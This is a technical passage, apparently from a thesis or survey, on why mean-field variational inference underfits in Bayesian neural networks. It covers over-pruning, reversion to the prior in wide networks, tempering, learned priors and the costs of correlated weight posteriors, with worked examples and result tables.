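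In 2022 Farquhar still considered it unproven that variational inference finds the good mean-field distributions that deep networks contain, and noted that practitioners rarely use mean-field inference because its results are poor. In the thesis, Farquhar attributed these results more to the optimisation, particularly the noise in gradients estimated from high-dimensional Gaussian samples, than to the assumption of independence. Noise cannot fully explain the poor results in small regression networks, because Foong and colleagues averaged 32 draws of the weights at every step and the networks still lost the uncertainty they had started with.

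## Why wide networks with independent weights fall back to the prior

Widening a network's layers lets it represent more functions and usually improves accuracy under ordinary training, but it often reduces accuracy under variational training with independent weights. Variational training switches off many of the extra hidden units, which still add noise to the predictions. In some networks, the best mean-field fit reverts to the prior as width grows, regardless of the data. Unlike in a linear model, this reversion can affect the mean prediction as well as the variance.

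The proposed trade-off is to accept a simple posterior so that a larger model is computationally feasible, but the larger model may make the approximation worse.

### Hidden units that training switches off

Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, examined a mean-field network they had trained on the Boston Housing data, with 13 inputs and one hidden layer of 50 tanh units. In 39 of the 50 units, the outgoing weight was close to zero with very little variance, and the incoming weights had returned to the prior. The network's predictions therefore depended almost entirely on the other 11 units. Trippe and Turner named this over-pruning.

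Switching a unit off reduces the KL term. Each unit in this network has 14 incoming weights, counting the bias, and one outgoing weight. Under a standard Gaussian prior, holding each incoming weight to a standard deviation of 0.1 adds at least 25 nats in total. If the outgoing weight is held near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the unit barely affects the output. Its incoming weights can then return to the prior, where they add nothing to the KL term, and the outgoing weight adds only 4.1 nats. The unit therefore stays on only if it improves the expected log-likelihood by more than about 21 nats.

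When an outgoing weight is exactly zero, the data carry no information about the weights that feed into that unit, so their exact posterior is the prior. An independent Gaussian fits that posterior perfectly and removes the invariance gap for those weights. Over-pruning therefore raises the ELBO by moving to a region where the posterior is easy to approximate, not by explaining the data better. In the housing network, the ELBO rose throughout training, but the predictive log-likelihood improved at first and then got worse on both the training and test data, which is a sign of underfitting.

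Trippe and Turner tested whether poor optimisation was the reason mean-field training switches off hidden units. They drew a network of 50 hidden units from the prior, generated 5, 25 or 100 noisy observations from it, and started the mean-field fit at the true weights with small variances. Training still switched off many units, and more of them when there were fewer observations. Functions drawn from the fit looked like staircases, with one step for each remaining tanh unit. With only five observations, a good approximation would have broad distributions over most of the outgoing weights, but this one concentrated them tightly around zero.

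They then compared variational families on six regression data sets, again with 50 tanh units. One family has fixed variances. A search on held-out data determines the amount of noise before training, and training then adjusts only the means. This family cannot switch a unit off, because it cannot narrow the distribution of one outgoing weight and leave the others wide. The table gives the average test log-likelihood in nats, where higher is better. The HMC figures come from an earlier study of the same data sets.

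| Data set | Fixed variances | Mean-field | Full covariance within layers | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −2.54 | −2.62 | −2.89 | −2.27 |
| Concrete | −3.07 | −3.00 | −3.24 | −2.72 |
| Energy | −0.58 | −0.57 | −1.16 | −0.93 |
| Power | −2.78 | −2.79 | −2.83 | −2.70 |
| Wine | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.98 | −0.91 |
| Yacht | −0.70 | −1.00 | −2.26 | −1.62 |

The mean-field family includes every fixed-variance distribution, and the full-covariance family includes every mean-field distribution, so the richer families can always reach an ELBO at least as high, given the same prior. Yet fixed variances gave better predictions than mean-field inference on four of the six data sets, and mean-field inference did better than full covariance on all six, though the two were nearly equal on wine.

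There is little evidence that fixed variances beat mean-field inference by more than luck, since only the yacht result shows a clear margin. The full-covariance networks may have scored badly because they were harder to train. Trippe and Turner trained the two simpler families with the local reparameterisation trick, which draws noise for each unit's total input instead of for each weight and so gives less noisy gradients, but they could not use it with full covariance.

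### Noise from switched-off units

A switched-off unit still affects the predictions a little, because its outgoing weight is not exactly zero. Tomczak, Swaroop and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Collapsed Variational Bounds for Bayesian Neural Networks*, using a network of 50 ReLU units trained on 200 examples from the housing data. They deleted hidden units one at a time, starting with those whose incoming weights were closest to the prior. Deleting the switched-off units improved the test log-likelihood, and only the last four units were modelling the data.

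The noise adds up in a wide layer. Suppose a ReLU unit has 13 standardised inputs and a bias, all with standard Gaussian weights, and an outgoing weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. The unit adds about 0.0007 to the predictive variance. A thousand such units add 0.7, which is most of the variance of an output scaled to variance 1. Training can reduce the noise by narrowing the outgoing weights further, but halving their standard deviations adds 0.7 nats per unit to the KL divergence from the prior. The total increase grows with the width of the layer, while the amount of information in the data stays the same.

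### The best mean-field fit at large width

Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* that, for a large class of networks, the mean-field approximation ignores the data entirely in the limit of infinite width. Their networks have standard Gaussian priors on the weights and $M$ units in each hidden layer, and each layer after the first divides its weighted sums by $\sqrt{M}$. Under this scaling, the exact posterior approaches that of the infinite-width Gaussian process. The activation function must have a bounded slope and be odd, meaning that $\phi(-z) = -\phi(z)$, as with tanh or no activation at all.

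For networks of any depth with Gaussian noise and a fixed data set, the predictive distribution with the highest ELBO in the mean-field family converges to the prior predictive as the width increases (Theorem 1). The theorem excludes the output bias, which can only shift every prediction by the same constant.

For wide networks with odd activations, maximising the ELBO cannot select the good distributions that the mean-field family contains. Foong and colleagues' experiment on deep networks had left open whether it could.

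A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose the data set has 10 observations, a single input with mean square 1, noise variance 1, and a least-squares slope of 1. The network is linear with one hidden layer and no biases, so its slope is $\frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}\sum_m v_m u_m$, where $u_m$ and $v_m$ are the incoming and outgoing weights of unit $m$.

  1. As in the averaging model, the KL term has a limit that does not depend on the width, because the best fit must improve on the prior's expected log-likelihood by at least its KL term. If the observations lie exactly on the line, the prior's expected squared errors add up to 20, and a perfect fit would gain half of that. The KL term is therefore at most 10 nats.
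  2. A limited KL term moves the mean prediction less and less as the width grows. Because the weights are independent, the mean slope is $\frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}\sum_m \mathbb{E}[v_m]\,\mathbb{E}[u_m]$. Moving a weight's mean away from zero costs half its square in nats, so the sum of products cannot exceed the KL term. The mean slope is then at most $10/\sqrt{M}$, which is 0.1 for 10,000 units and 0.01 for a million.

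The second step works for tanh too, because a tanh unit has an average activation of zero when the means of its incoming weights are zero. A longer argument shows that the output variance also returns to its prior value. With Gaussian noise, the expected log-likelihood depends only on the mean and variance of the outputs. Once both have returned to their prior values, the expected log-likelihood is no better than under the prior. No gain is left to offset a positive KL term, so the KL term goes to zero as well.

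The exact posterior avoids this through correlations between weights. Reversing the signs of $u_m$ and $v_m$ together leaves the function unchanged, so both have a posterior mean of zero, and the slope comes entirely from their covariance. In the example, the exact mean slope approaches $10/11$, or 0.91, as the network widens. With 10,000 units, this slope requires a covariance of only about 0.009 between the two weights of each unit. Correlations this small were just as important in the linear averaging model.

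Coker and colleagues trained networks on two observations, at −1 and 1, and found that the mean prediction of networks with more than about 1,000 units was within roughly 0.01 of zero. They also trained tanh networks on data about concrete and several synthetic data sets. The wider the network, the closer its mean was to the prior's and the larger its test error.

The bounds are too loose to predict the width at which a particular network will fail, and reversion was observed at much smaller widths than they require. They do show that the amount of data matters. The limit on the KL term grows in proportion to the number of observations $N$, so the proof requires the width to be much larger than $N^2$ with one hidden layer, and much larger than $N^{L+1}$ with $L$ hidden layers. This suggests that deeper networks revert more slowly, but in linear networks a given KL term moves the mean less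 when there are more layers, which suggests that they revert faster. Coker and colleagues leave the effect of depth as an open problem.

### Why ReLU networks can escape

The proof fails for ReLU because a ReLU unit has a positive average activation even when all its weights have mean zero. With one input and a bias, that average is $0.40\sqrt{1+x^2}$ under the prior. Raising the mean of every outgoing weight from 0 to $1/\sqrt{M}$ increases the mean prediction by $0.40\sqrt{1+x^2}$ and adds a total of half a nat to the KL divergence from the prior, at any width. A wide ReLU network can therefore learn this particular shape with very little increase in KL divergence.

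Coker and colleagues use this to prove that for essentially any activation that is not odd, there is a data set for which the best mean-field fit stays away from the prior. Their ReLU network with about four million hidden units did fit a data set of this kind. The same architecture stayed close to the prior on the two observations, where the shape with a low KL penalty did not help. Although the theorem on convergence to the prior does not cover ReLU networks, wider ones always fitted the other data sets less well than narrower ones, whether or not they moved towards the prior.

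### An exact answer for linear networks

In *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026) found the exact best mean-field fit for a linear network with one hidden layer, rather than a bound on it. They prove that if the inputs are standardised and uncorrelated, at most one hidden unit is active, whatever the width, and all the others have means of zero. This extreme over-pruning occurs at the global optimum, so optimisation errors do not cause it.

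They also prove that above a certain width, no unit is active. In the example with ten observations, a mean slope of $w$ improves the expected log-likelihood by at most $10w - 5w^2$ nats. One unit can produce that slope only if the means of its two weights multiply to $w\sqrt{M}$, which adds at least $w\sqrt{M}$ nats to the KL divergence from the prior. Splitting the slope among several units would not reduce this minimum. At 100 units the KL divergence rises by at least $10w$, which exceeds the gain for every positive $w$, so the best mean slope is zero.

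Solving Zhang and Randrianarisoa's optimality conditions for this example gives a mean slope of $0.9 - \sqrt{M}/10$, which reaches zero at 81 units. The table shows the resulting distribution of the slope.

| Hidden units $M$ | Active units | Mean slope | Standard deviation of slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| 49 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
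| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Exact posterior, infinite width | – | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Prior | – | 0 | 1.00 |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the inactive units. With 25 units, the active one contributes a variance of 0.09 and the other 24 contribute 0.56.

For $n$ observations with noise variance $\sigma^2$, $d$ inputs and a vector $R$ of least-squares slopes, the threshold is $n^2 \lVert R \rVert^2 / (\sigma^4 d)$ units. It grows with the square of the number of observations, as in Coker and colleagues' bound. With 1,000 observations instead of ten, the threshold in the example rises from 100 units to a million, and a network of 10,000 units keeps a mean slope of 0.90. The mean is therefore least prone to fall back to the prior when data are plentiful, which is also when there is least posterior uncertainty to represent. The threshold falls with the square of the noise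 variance, so a noise variance of 10 lowers the threshold for 1,000 observations to 10,000 units.

### Tempering the likelihood

The common remedy is to multiply the KL term by a temperature $T$ below 1, which is equivalent to raising the likelihood to the power $1/T$ (likelihood tempering). Practitioners did this long before anyone had a theory of how small $T$ should be. Zhang and Randrianarisoa asked how $T$ should depend on the network's width.

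In the example, tempering changes the KL penalty for a mean slope $w$ from $w\sqrt{M}$ to $Tw\sqrt{M}$. The mean can move away from zero only if $T$ is below $10/\sqrt{M}$, which is 0.1 for a network of 10,000 units. Halving the KL term, a typical adjustment, raises the width limit only from 100 units to 400.

Correcting the variance requires a much lower temperature than correcting the mean, because the variance is spread over all the units while a single unit produces the mean. Each inactive unit contributes about $1/M$ to the variance of the slope. Removing that contribution would improve the expected log-likelihood by only about $5/M$ nats, but narrowing the unit's weights adds a KL penalty that does not shrink with $M$. Narrowing them therefore improves the objective only once the temperature falls to order $1/M$.

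Zhang and Randrianarisoa worked out the limit for every schedule of the form $T = \tau/M^c$, where $\tau$ and $c$ are positive constants. The table applies their formulas to the example.

| Temperature | Mean slope at infinite width | Standard deviation of slope at infinite width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $0.91/\sqrt{M}$ | 0.91 | 1 |
| $1/M^{3/4}$ | 1 | 1 |
| $5/M$ | 1 | 0.50 |
| $1.30/M$ | 1 | 0.30 |
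| $1/M^2$ | 1 | 0 |
| Exact posterior, no tempering | 0.91 | 0.30 |

No schedule of this form recovers both the exact mean and the exact standard deviation. A temperature low enough to correct the standard deviation moves the mean past its correct value to the least-squares slope, as if there were no prior.

In the example the overshoot is small, because ten observations with little noise outweigh the prior. It is larger in Zhang and Randrianarisoa's simulation, which has 40 observations of noise variance 20 and two inputs. At their test point the exact posterior mean is 1.03, but any schedule that corrects the variance gives a mean of 2.05. The limits can also appear so slowly that a slightly wrong schedule could look right at realistic widths. With $c = 0.95$, the variance first fell to 0.29, close to the exact value of 0.25, at about 1,000 units. It then rose towards the prior's 0.5, but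 had reached only 0.36 at 268 million units.

Odgers and colleagues point out that cooling the whole posterior avoids this conflict in linear regression. In the linear network, the mean also needs correcting, and nobody has yet worked out what cooling the whole posterior would do there. It is also unknown whether nonlinear or deeper networks have the same two temperature scales, or whether gradient training reaches the optimum that the theorems describe.

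### Setting the temperature from the size of the network

Two earlier proposals also make the temperature inversely proportional to the size of the model. *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks* (Huix, Durmus and colleagues, 2022) studies networks with one hidden layer whose output is the average of the units' contributions, so the sum is divided by $M$ instead of $\sqrt{M}$. Here the untempered fit returns to the prior even with ReLU activations, and with cross-entropy loss as well as squared error. The low-KL shift that otherwise prevents this in ReLU networks is no longer available, because moving the mean prediction by a fixed amount now increases the KL divergence in proportion to the width.

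Huix and colleagues prove that the two terms of the ELBO stay in balance if the temperature is $\tau n/M$, where $n$ is the number of observations. *Law of Large Numbers for Bayesian two-layer Neural Network* (2023) later supported this choice by proving that Bayes by Backprop has a well-defined limit under the same weighting as the network widens. The drawback is that, with the averaging scale, the prior over functions shrinks to a single function at infinite width. Scaling by $\sqrt{M}$ keeps a spread of functions in the prior, and with that scaling a temperature of order $1/M$ pushes the mean all the way to least squares.

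The rule also leaves the constant $\tau$ unspecified. Huix and colleagues varied it for a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy and confidence were both high at small values of $\tau$ and low at large ones. Calibration error was low at both extremes because confidence matched accuracy there. It was highest in between, because confidence fell faster than accuracy as $\tau$ increased. Tuning $\tau$ by calibration error alone could therefore produce a network that has learned very little.

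Harvey and colleagues set the temperature to the number of training examples divided by the number of weights. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a single variance shared by all the weights, as in their linear model. Maximising the ordinary ELBO gave an accuracy of 28.6 per cent, and maximising the tempered objective gave 87.3 per cent. The more accurate distribution belonged to the same family but had a lower ordinary ELBO at every prior variance they tried, so maximising the ordinary ELBO did not select it.

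The network has more than a million weights, so the tempered objective treats each image as if it had appeared over a thousand times. Good accuracy after such a large change to the evidence does not show that the remaining uncertainty is right. In the example with ten observations, this rule gives $T = 5/M$ if the prior stays fixed, which makes the slope's standard deviation 0.50, too large by two thirds. On the sine-wave data that the ordinary ELBO had fitted with too much uncertainty, the tempered fit matched the exact posterior well near the data but was overconfident far from it.

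### Learning the prior

Tomczak and colleagues changed the prior and kept the likelihood the same. In the simpler version of their method, each weight's prior has an unknown mean, which itself has a Gaussian prior centred on zero. For any distribution over the weights, a formula gives the best distribution over these prior means. Substituting this formula into the ELBO removes the prior means from the optimisation and leaves what Tomczak and colleagues call a collapsed bound.

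Unlike the ordinary ELBO, the collapsed bound multiplies the penalty on the weights' means by a factor between 0 and 1, with a suggested default of 0.05. With a standard Gaussian prior, moving a weight's mean from 0 to 1 then adds 0.025 nats to the penalty instead of 0.5. The penalty on the variances does not change. The bound also includes a constant penalty, 1.5 nats per weight at the default setting, which does not affect training but is a reason not to make the factor very small.

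ReLU networks have an easier way to keep switched-off units inactive. Tomczak and colleagues found that the biases of these units moved to about −2, so the units rarely became active, whatever their other weights were. In a second version, which also learns the prior variances, the weight distributions of switched-off units became very narrow instead of returning to a wide prior.

The table gives their error rates on MNIST for networks with two hidden layers.

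| Method | 400 units per layer | 800 units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field | 2.42% | 2.58% |
| Mean-field, KL term halved | 2.43% | 2.56% |
| Fixed variances | 1.67% | 1.58% |
| Mean-field, learned prior means | 1.34% | 1.42% |

Halving the KL term made no difference. Holding the variances fixed removed most of the excess error, which supports Trippe and Turner's view that learned variances cause this error by allowing units to be switched off.

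Learned prior means also improved larger image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 had an error rate of 22.9 per cent with the standard prior and 13.3 per cent with learned prior means, compared with 15.3 per cent for the single most probable setting of the weights. On STL-10, a smaller data set, learned prior means reduced the error from 67 to 40 per cent, but the most probable setting had an error of only 29 per cent.

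A fixed factor cannot prevent reversion to the prior at every width. In the linear example, multiplying the penalty on the means by 0.05 raises the width at which the slope must vanish from 100 units to 40,000. The linear network also cannot switch off its inactive units, so their noise would remain. Tomczak and colleagues' results show that the method works at widths people use, and that much of the underfitting at those widths comes from combining independent weights with a fixed, zero-centred prior.

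### Whether a tempered posterior is still Bayesian

With Gaussian noise, raising the likelihood to the power $1/T$ gives the ordinary likelihood for noise variance $T\sigma^2$. A tempered posterior is then the exact posterior of a different model, in which the observations are more precise, and whether tempering is reasonable depends on whether that model is plausible. With 10,000 hidden units, the temperature that corrects the variance in the example is 0.00013, so tempering amounts to assuming a noise variance of 0.00013 when the actual variance is 1.

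*Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) points out a further difficulty in classification, which is that tempered class probabilities may no longer add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, so a prediction of 0.5 for each of two classes becomes 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to only 0.5. A confident prediction of 0.99 and 0.01 becomes 0.98 and 0.0001, which still add up to almost 1. Tempering thus favours functions that make confident predictions, and the paper shows that a prior favouring such functions can perform about as well with the standard likelihood.

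*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) offers a related defence of tempering, arguing that a tempered posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior with a new likelihood and prior, and that the new prior favours functions with confident predictions at the training inputs. If tempering helps, the original model probably assumed too much noise in the labels. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) similarly treats a tempered likelihood as a way to represent the modeller's beliefs about the observations more accurately.

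These defences suit a temperature that corrects a mistaken model, but not one that has to fall as the network widens. Adding hidden units is no reason to think the labels are less noisy. The exact posterior of the wide network does not need the correction either, since it already approaches a sensible limit at $T = 1$. Tempering it at any rate $\tau/M^c$ would make it collapse onto the least-squares fit. In a wide mean-field network, the temperature compensates for the approximation, so the result should be judged by how closely its predictions match those of the exact posterior.

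Under the scaling that Huix and colleagues propose as a remedy, the tempered objective approaches ordinary loss minimisation with a penalty, applied to a distribution over hidden units. Unlike a typical Bayesian posterior, the resulting weight distribution does not narrow as observations accumulate, so they warn against reading its spread as Bayesian uncertainty.

Learned priors avoid this objection because the collapsed bound is still a lower bound on the log probability of the data under a model with unknown prior means. Tomczak and colleagues found that penalty factors that gave a higher bound also tended to give better test likelihoods, so a practitioner can use the bound to choose an approximate value for the factor without a validation set.

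## Correlated and more flexible weight posteriors, and what they cost

The fourth premise is that families that keep the dependence between weights need too much memory and computation for large networks. The usual argument is that a full covariance matrix for one layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights takes up 2 terabytes. Researchers who wanted correlations rarely tried to store that matrix, and instead chose families that determine its 500 billion covariances from far fewer numbers.

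### Memory and computation for one layer

The table lists what each family requires for that layer. The matrix Gaussian has one covariance matrix for the layer's rows and another for its columns. The low-rank family adds 20 shared directions of variation to independent noise. The product family, which Toure and Stephens use, multiplies two random matrices of 1,000 by 20. The last two columns give the computation for a forward pass as a multiple of the million multiplications per example needed with fixed weights.

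| Family | Numbers stored | Memory | Multiplications per draw | Forward pass, 100 examples sharing one draw | Forward pass, separate noise per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field | 2 million | 8 MB | 1 million | 1.01 | 2 |
| Matrix Gaussian | 2 million | 8 MB | 1 billion | 11 | 2 |
| Low-rank plus diagonal, rank 20 | 22 million | 88 MB | 21 million | 1.2 | 22 |
| Full covariance | 500 billion | 2 TB | 500 billion | 5,000 | 500,000 |
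| Product of factors, rank 20 | 80,000 | 0.3 MB | 20 million | 1.2 | 0.08 |

Backpropagation multiplies the computation needed to draw the weights and to use them by similar factors, so the ratios for a whole training step are roughly the same as for the forward pass. The ratios of measured times can differ considerably, because graphics processors multiply matrices much faster than they generate random numbers or move them through memory.

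A full-covariance Gaussian needs more memory than the mean-field family, but the matrix Gaussian needs no more than mean-field, and the product family needs a twenty-fifth as much.

### Noise in the gradients

Less computation per training step helps little if noisier gradients mean that training needs many more steps. When all the examples in a batch share one draw of the weights, a larger batch does not average out the noise from that draw. Suppose the random weights give each example's gradient a variance of 1, and sharing them gives any two examples a covariance of 0.5. The average over 100 examples then has variance $0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.5 = 0.505$, and a batch of 10,000 would reduce it only to 0.50. With separate noise for each example, the variance over 100 examples would be 0.01. Reaching that variance with shared draws would take about 50 draws per step.

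Drawing a million weights separately for each of 100 examples is expensive. Diederik Kingma and colleagues found a shortcut in 2015, the local reparameterisation trick. A unit's total input is $a = \sum_i w_i x_i$, and if the weights are independent Gaussians, $a$ is Gaussian too:

$$a \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(\sum_i \mu_i x_i,\; \sum_i \sigma_i^2 x_i^2\Big).$$

Training can therefore draw $a$ directly, which takes 1,000 random numbers per example for the layer instead of a million. The expected log-likelihood stays the same, because each example's loss depends on the weights only through these totals. The trick is not exact for convolutions, which apply the same weights at many positions in an image. This makes the totals at different positions correlated, and drawing them separately ignores the correlation.

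Flipout, which Yeming Wen and colleagues introduced in 2018, works for convolutions. It draws one perturbation $\Delta W$ for the whole batch and randomly flips the signs of its rows and columns for each example. If the entries of $\Delta W$ are independent and symmetric about zero, flipping signs does not change their distribution, so each example gets a valid draw that is uncorrelated with the others. The layer computes $\bar{W}x + r \circ (\Delta W (s \circ x))$, where $\bar W$ is the mean weight matrix, $r$ and $s$ are vectors of random signs and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. This takes two matrix products instead of one.

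Correlations between weights can rule out these shortcuts, as they did in Trippe and Turner's full-covariance networks. The low-rank family needs 20 extra matrix products per example to give each one its own noise.

Moment matching avoids random draws by computing the mean and covariance of each layer's outputs from those of the previous layer, treating the outputs as Gaussian. For a ReLU unit whose total input has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the mean output is $m\,\Phi(m/s) + s\,\phi(m/s)$, where $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of a standard Gaussian. Covariances between units are harder to compute, so earlier methods assumed small variances, zero means or independent units. Assuming independence can cause large errors. If 100 hidden units all copy an input with variance 1, their average also has variance 1, but the independence assumption gives 0.01.

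Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, derived exact formulas for these covariances for ReLU and several other activations. In random networks with a large input variance, the usual linear approximation's median KL divergence from the true mean and covariance was about 340 times theirs. They also trained Bayesian networks with one hidden layer by sampling, then tried to reproduce the predictive distributions without sampling. On the two of eleven regression data sets that they highlight, exact matching came closer than a series approximation with up to five terms, but it was still imperfect because the product of a random weight and a random input is not Gaussian.

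Kuang and Lin also point out that good test results do not show that a deterministic method computes the right variances. Training with a wrong formula can adjust the variational parameters until the errors cancel. Their method has no formula for softmax or attention, and they did not try it on large networks, where passing all the covariances through a layer of 1,000 units takes more than a billion multiplications per example.

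### Matrix Gaussians

A matrix Gaussian draws a layer's weights as $W = M + A E B^\top$, where $M$ is the mean and $E$ is a matrix of independent standard Gaussian noise. With $U = AA^\top$ and $V = BB^\top$, the covariance of two weights is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w_{ij}, w_{kl}) = U_{ik} V_{jl}.$$

About a million numbers thus determine all 500 billion covariances, so the covariances cannot vary freely. If the weights in columns 3 and 7 have a correlation of 0.5 in one row, they have it in every row. This restriction does no harm in linear regression with several outputs if the outputs have the same noise variance and prior, because the weights for each output then have the same posterior covariance and a matrix Gaussian fits the exact posterior. The matrix Gaussian family allows strongly negative correlations between output weights, so the bound on in-between uncertainty in shallow networks does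 not apply to it.

Sampling separate noise for each example also takes little computation. For an input $x$, the layer's output has the same distribution as $Mx + \lVert B^\top x \rVert A z$, where $z$ is a vector of 1,000 standard Gaussians. Computing this takes only twice as many multiplications as an ordinary layer.

Christos Louizos and Max Welling introduced the family to variational networks in 2016. To save memory, they proposed keeping only the diagonals of $U$ and $V$. The layer then needs 1,002,000 numbers, about half as many as mean-field inference, but diagonal $U$ and $V$ make the weights independent again.

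Noisy K-FAC, which Guodong Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, keeps both matrices in full. It estimates one from the activations entering the layer and the other from the gradients leaving it. The K-FAC optimiser already collects these statistics to compute its steps, so the main extra computation is periodically inverting two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices. On small regression benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues found that Noisy K-FAC predicted better than earlier variational methods and that its predictive variances were closer to HMC's. The advantage was small on CIFAR-10 and disappeared in the ImageNet comparison that Farquhar and colleagues compiled.

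### Low-rank covariances and the choice of correlations

Several successors to Barber and Bishop's 1997 compact covariance draw the weights as $w = \mu + \sqrt{d} \circ \epsilon + Lz$, where $\epsilon$ has one noise value per weight and $z$ has only $r$ values for the whole layer or network. At $r = 20$, this takes 11 times the memory of mean-field inference, whatever the size of the network. SLANG, a 2018 method by Aaron Mishkin and colleagues, applies the same structure to the inverse of the covariance and builds it from ordinary backpropagated gradients. They reported that it estimated uncertainty faster and more accurately than mean-field methods on standard benchmarks of the time.

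A low rank can still leave out the correlations that matter. In the wide linear network that fell back to the prior, which had ten observations, the slope was the sum of $v_m u_m$ over $M$ hidden units, divided by $\sqrt{M}$. If a family makes the two layers independent, as matrix Gaussians do, the mean slope still depends only on products of means. It therefore cannot exceed $10/\sqrt{M}$, however rich the correlations within each layer.

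Adding one parameter per hidden unit, the correlation $\rho$ between $u_m$ and $v_m$, removes this limit. If both weights have mean 0 and variance 1, the mean slope is $w = \sqrt{M}\rho$. When $\rho$ is small, the KL divergence from the prior is about $M\rho^2/2 = w^2/2$ nats, whatever the width. The best mean slope maximises $10w - 5w^2 - w^2/2$, which gives $w = 10/11$, the mean slope of the exact posterior in a very wide network. However, these correlations leave the slope's standard deviation near its prior value.

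A rank-20 covariance over both layers cannot correct the mean without adding too much to the KL term. With 10,000 hidden units, its 20 shared directions would have to produce all the covariance between the layers. This would add at least 58 nats, and the ten observations can justify at most 10. In this example the low-rank factor therefore does not correct the mean, even though it has 400,000 parameters and 10,000 well-placed ones are enough.

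### Flows and weights from a second network

All these families are Gaussian, so none can have two separate peaks. A normalising flow can. It starts from simple noise $\epsilon$ and passes it through a series of invertible functions. The density follows from the change of variables,

$$\log q(w) = \log q_0(\epsilon) - \log \left| \det \frac{\partial w}{\partial \epsilon} \right| .$$

A common design leaves half of the numbers unchanged at each stage and uses them to compute how to shift and scale the other half. Applying this directly to a million weights is impractical, because even a linear map from one half to the other has 250 billion entries.

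In 2017 Louizos and Welling reduced the problem by applying the flow to one multiplier per input unit. Their multiplicative normalising flows draw each weight as $w_{ij} = z_i \mu_{ij} + \sigma_{ij}\epsilon_{ij}$. All the weights leaving input unit $i$ share the multiplier $z_i$, and the flow makes the 1,000 multipliers depend on each other. Once the multipliers are fixed, the weights are independent Gaussians, so local reparameterisation still works. However, the density of the weights now involves an integral over the multipliers. Louizos and Welling bounded it using a further learned distribution, so the training objective is a looser bound than the ELBO. On small image classifiers, their method significantly improved both accuracy and uncertainty over mean-field inference.

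A second network can also generate the weights directly from noise. To produce the example layer's million weights, a generator with 100 units in its last hidden layer needs 100 million weights of its own. If there are fewer noise values than weights, the generated weights lie on a lower-dimensional surface in weight space, and their KL divergence from a Gaussian prior is infinite. Dropout has much the same problem. David Krueger and colleagues avoided both difficulties in 2017 by using an invertible generator and producing only a scale factor for each unit. Their networks were competitive in active learning and anomaly detection, but most individual weights had no distribution.

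### A flow based on singular learning theory

A flow usually starts from Gaussian noise. Wei and Lau (2023), in *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities*, used singular learning theory to choose a different starting distribution. This theory covers models in which many parameter settings give the same function. In simpler models, the posterior approaches a Gaussian as data accumulate, but in a network it generally doesn't. Wei and Lau's plots show that the posterior of the two-weight model $a \tanh(bx)$ is still far from Gaussian after 5,000 observations.

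In this theory, the log evidence $\log p(D)$ is also lower than the true distribution's log-likelihood by about $\lambda \log n$, where $n$ is the number of observations. In a simple model $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters, but in a network it can be much smaller. For a tanh network with 560 weights and data whose true mean is zero, $\lambda$ is 8.36 instead of 280. With 1,000 observations, $\lambda \log n$ is then about 58 nats instead of 1,934. For a variational family, the ELBO has its own coefficient of $\log n$, which is at least $\lambda$. If it is larger, the gap between the ELBO and $\log p(D)$ grows with $\log n$.

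A theorem from algebraic geometry guarantees that some change of coordinates gives the posterior a standard form, which a product of generalised gamma distributions can approximate. The gap then stops growing with $n$, at least when one coordinate alone determines $\lambda$. Nobody can compute this change of coordinates for a realistic network, so Wei and Lau trained a flow to approximate it, with generalised gamma noise as the flow's input.

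Wei and Lau compared gamma and Gaussian starting noise for flows in networks of up to 560 weights. When the flow was small, the gamma version had a clearly higher ELBO for ReLU and linear networks. The difference shrank as the flow became more flexible, and for tanh networks the Gaussian version sometimes had the higher ELBO. A higher ELBO did not always mean better predictions. In a tanh network with 115 hidden units and a small flow, the gamma version predicted better despite its lower ELBO. Wei and Lau explain that the ELBO and the prediction error depend on separate coefficients, so a variational family can come close to the posterior and still predict badly. They say their networks were small because flows are difficult to scale.

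### Equivalent modes and attempts to remove them

Reordering hidden units and flipping signs create separate copies of every mode. In ReLU networks, scaling a unit's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor stretches each copy into a ridge.

In the 2021 workshop paper *On Symmetries in Variational Bayesian Neural Nets*, Kurle, Januschowski and colleagues attribute much of the underfitting in variational networks to the reordering of units. The gap that reordering adds to the ELBO vanishes when all the units have the same weight distribution, so the objective favours making the units alike. A mixture of Gaussians covering every reordered copy would close the gap but would have far too many components to fit.

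One can instead change the network so that the copies are no longer equivalent. An earlier proposal required the biases in each layer to be in increasing order, but this has little effect when the biases are all close to zero. Kurle and colleagues added to each layer a fixed random matrix that carries the previous layer's values forward. Because this matrix stays fixed, reordering the learned weights changes the function. They tested the idea on 128 noisy points from a one-dimensional curve, using five hidden layers of 32 units. The standard mean-field network underfitted severely. The modified network fitted the data well, though they report that its uncertainty away from the data was still not good.

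This single experiment doesn't show that breaking the symmetry was the cause. The fixed matrices also carry the input through the network when the learned weights are close to the prior, and that alone could prevent underfitting. Reordering also seems too small an effect to explain underfitting in wide layers. In a layer of 1,000 units, it creates a gap of at most 5,900 nats, or 0.006 nats for each of the million weights. Directions in which the weights can move without changing any training output can create a far larger invariance gap.

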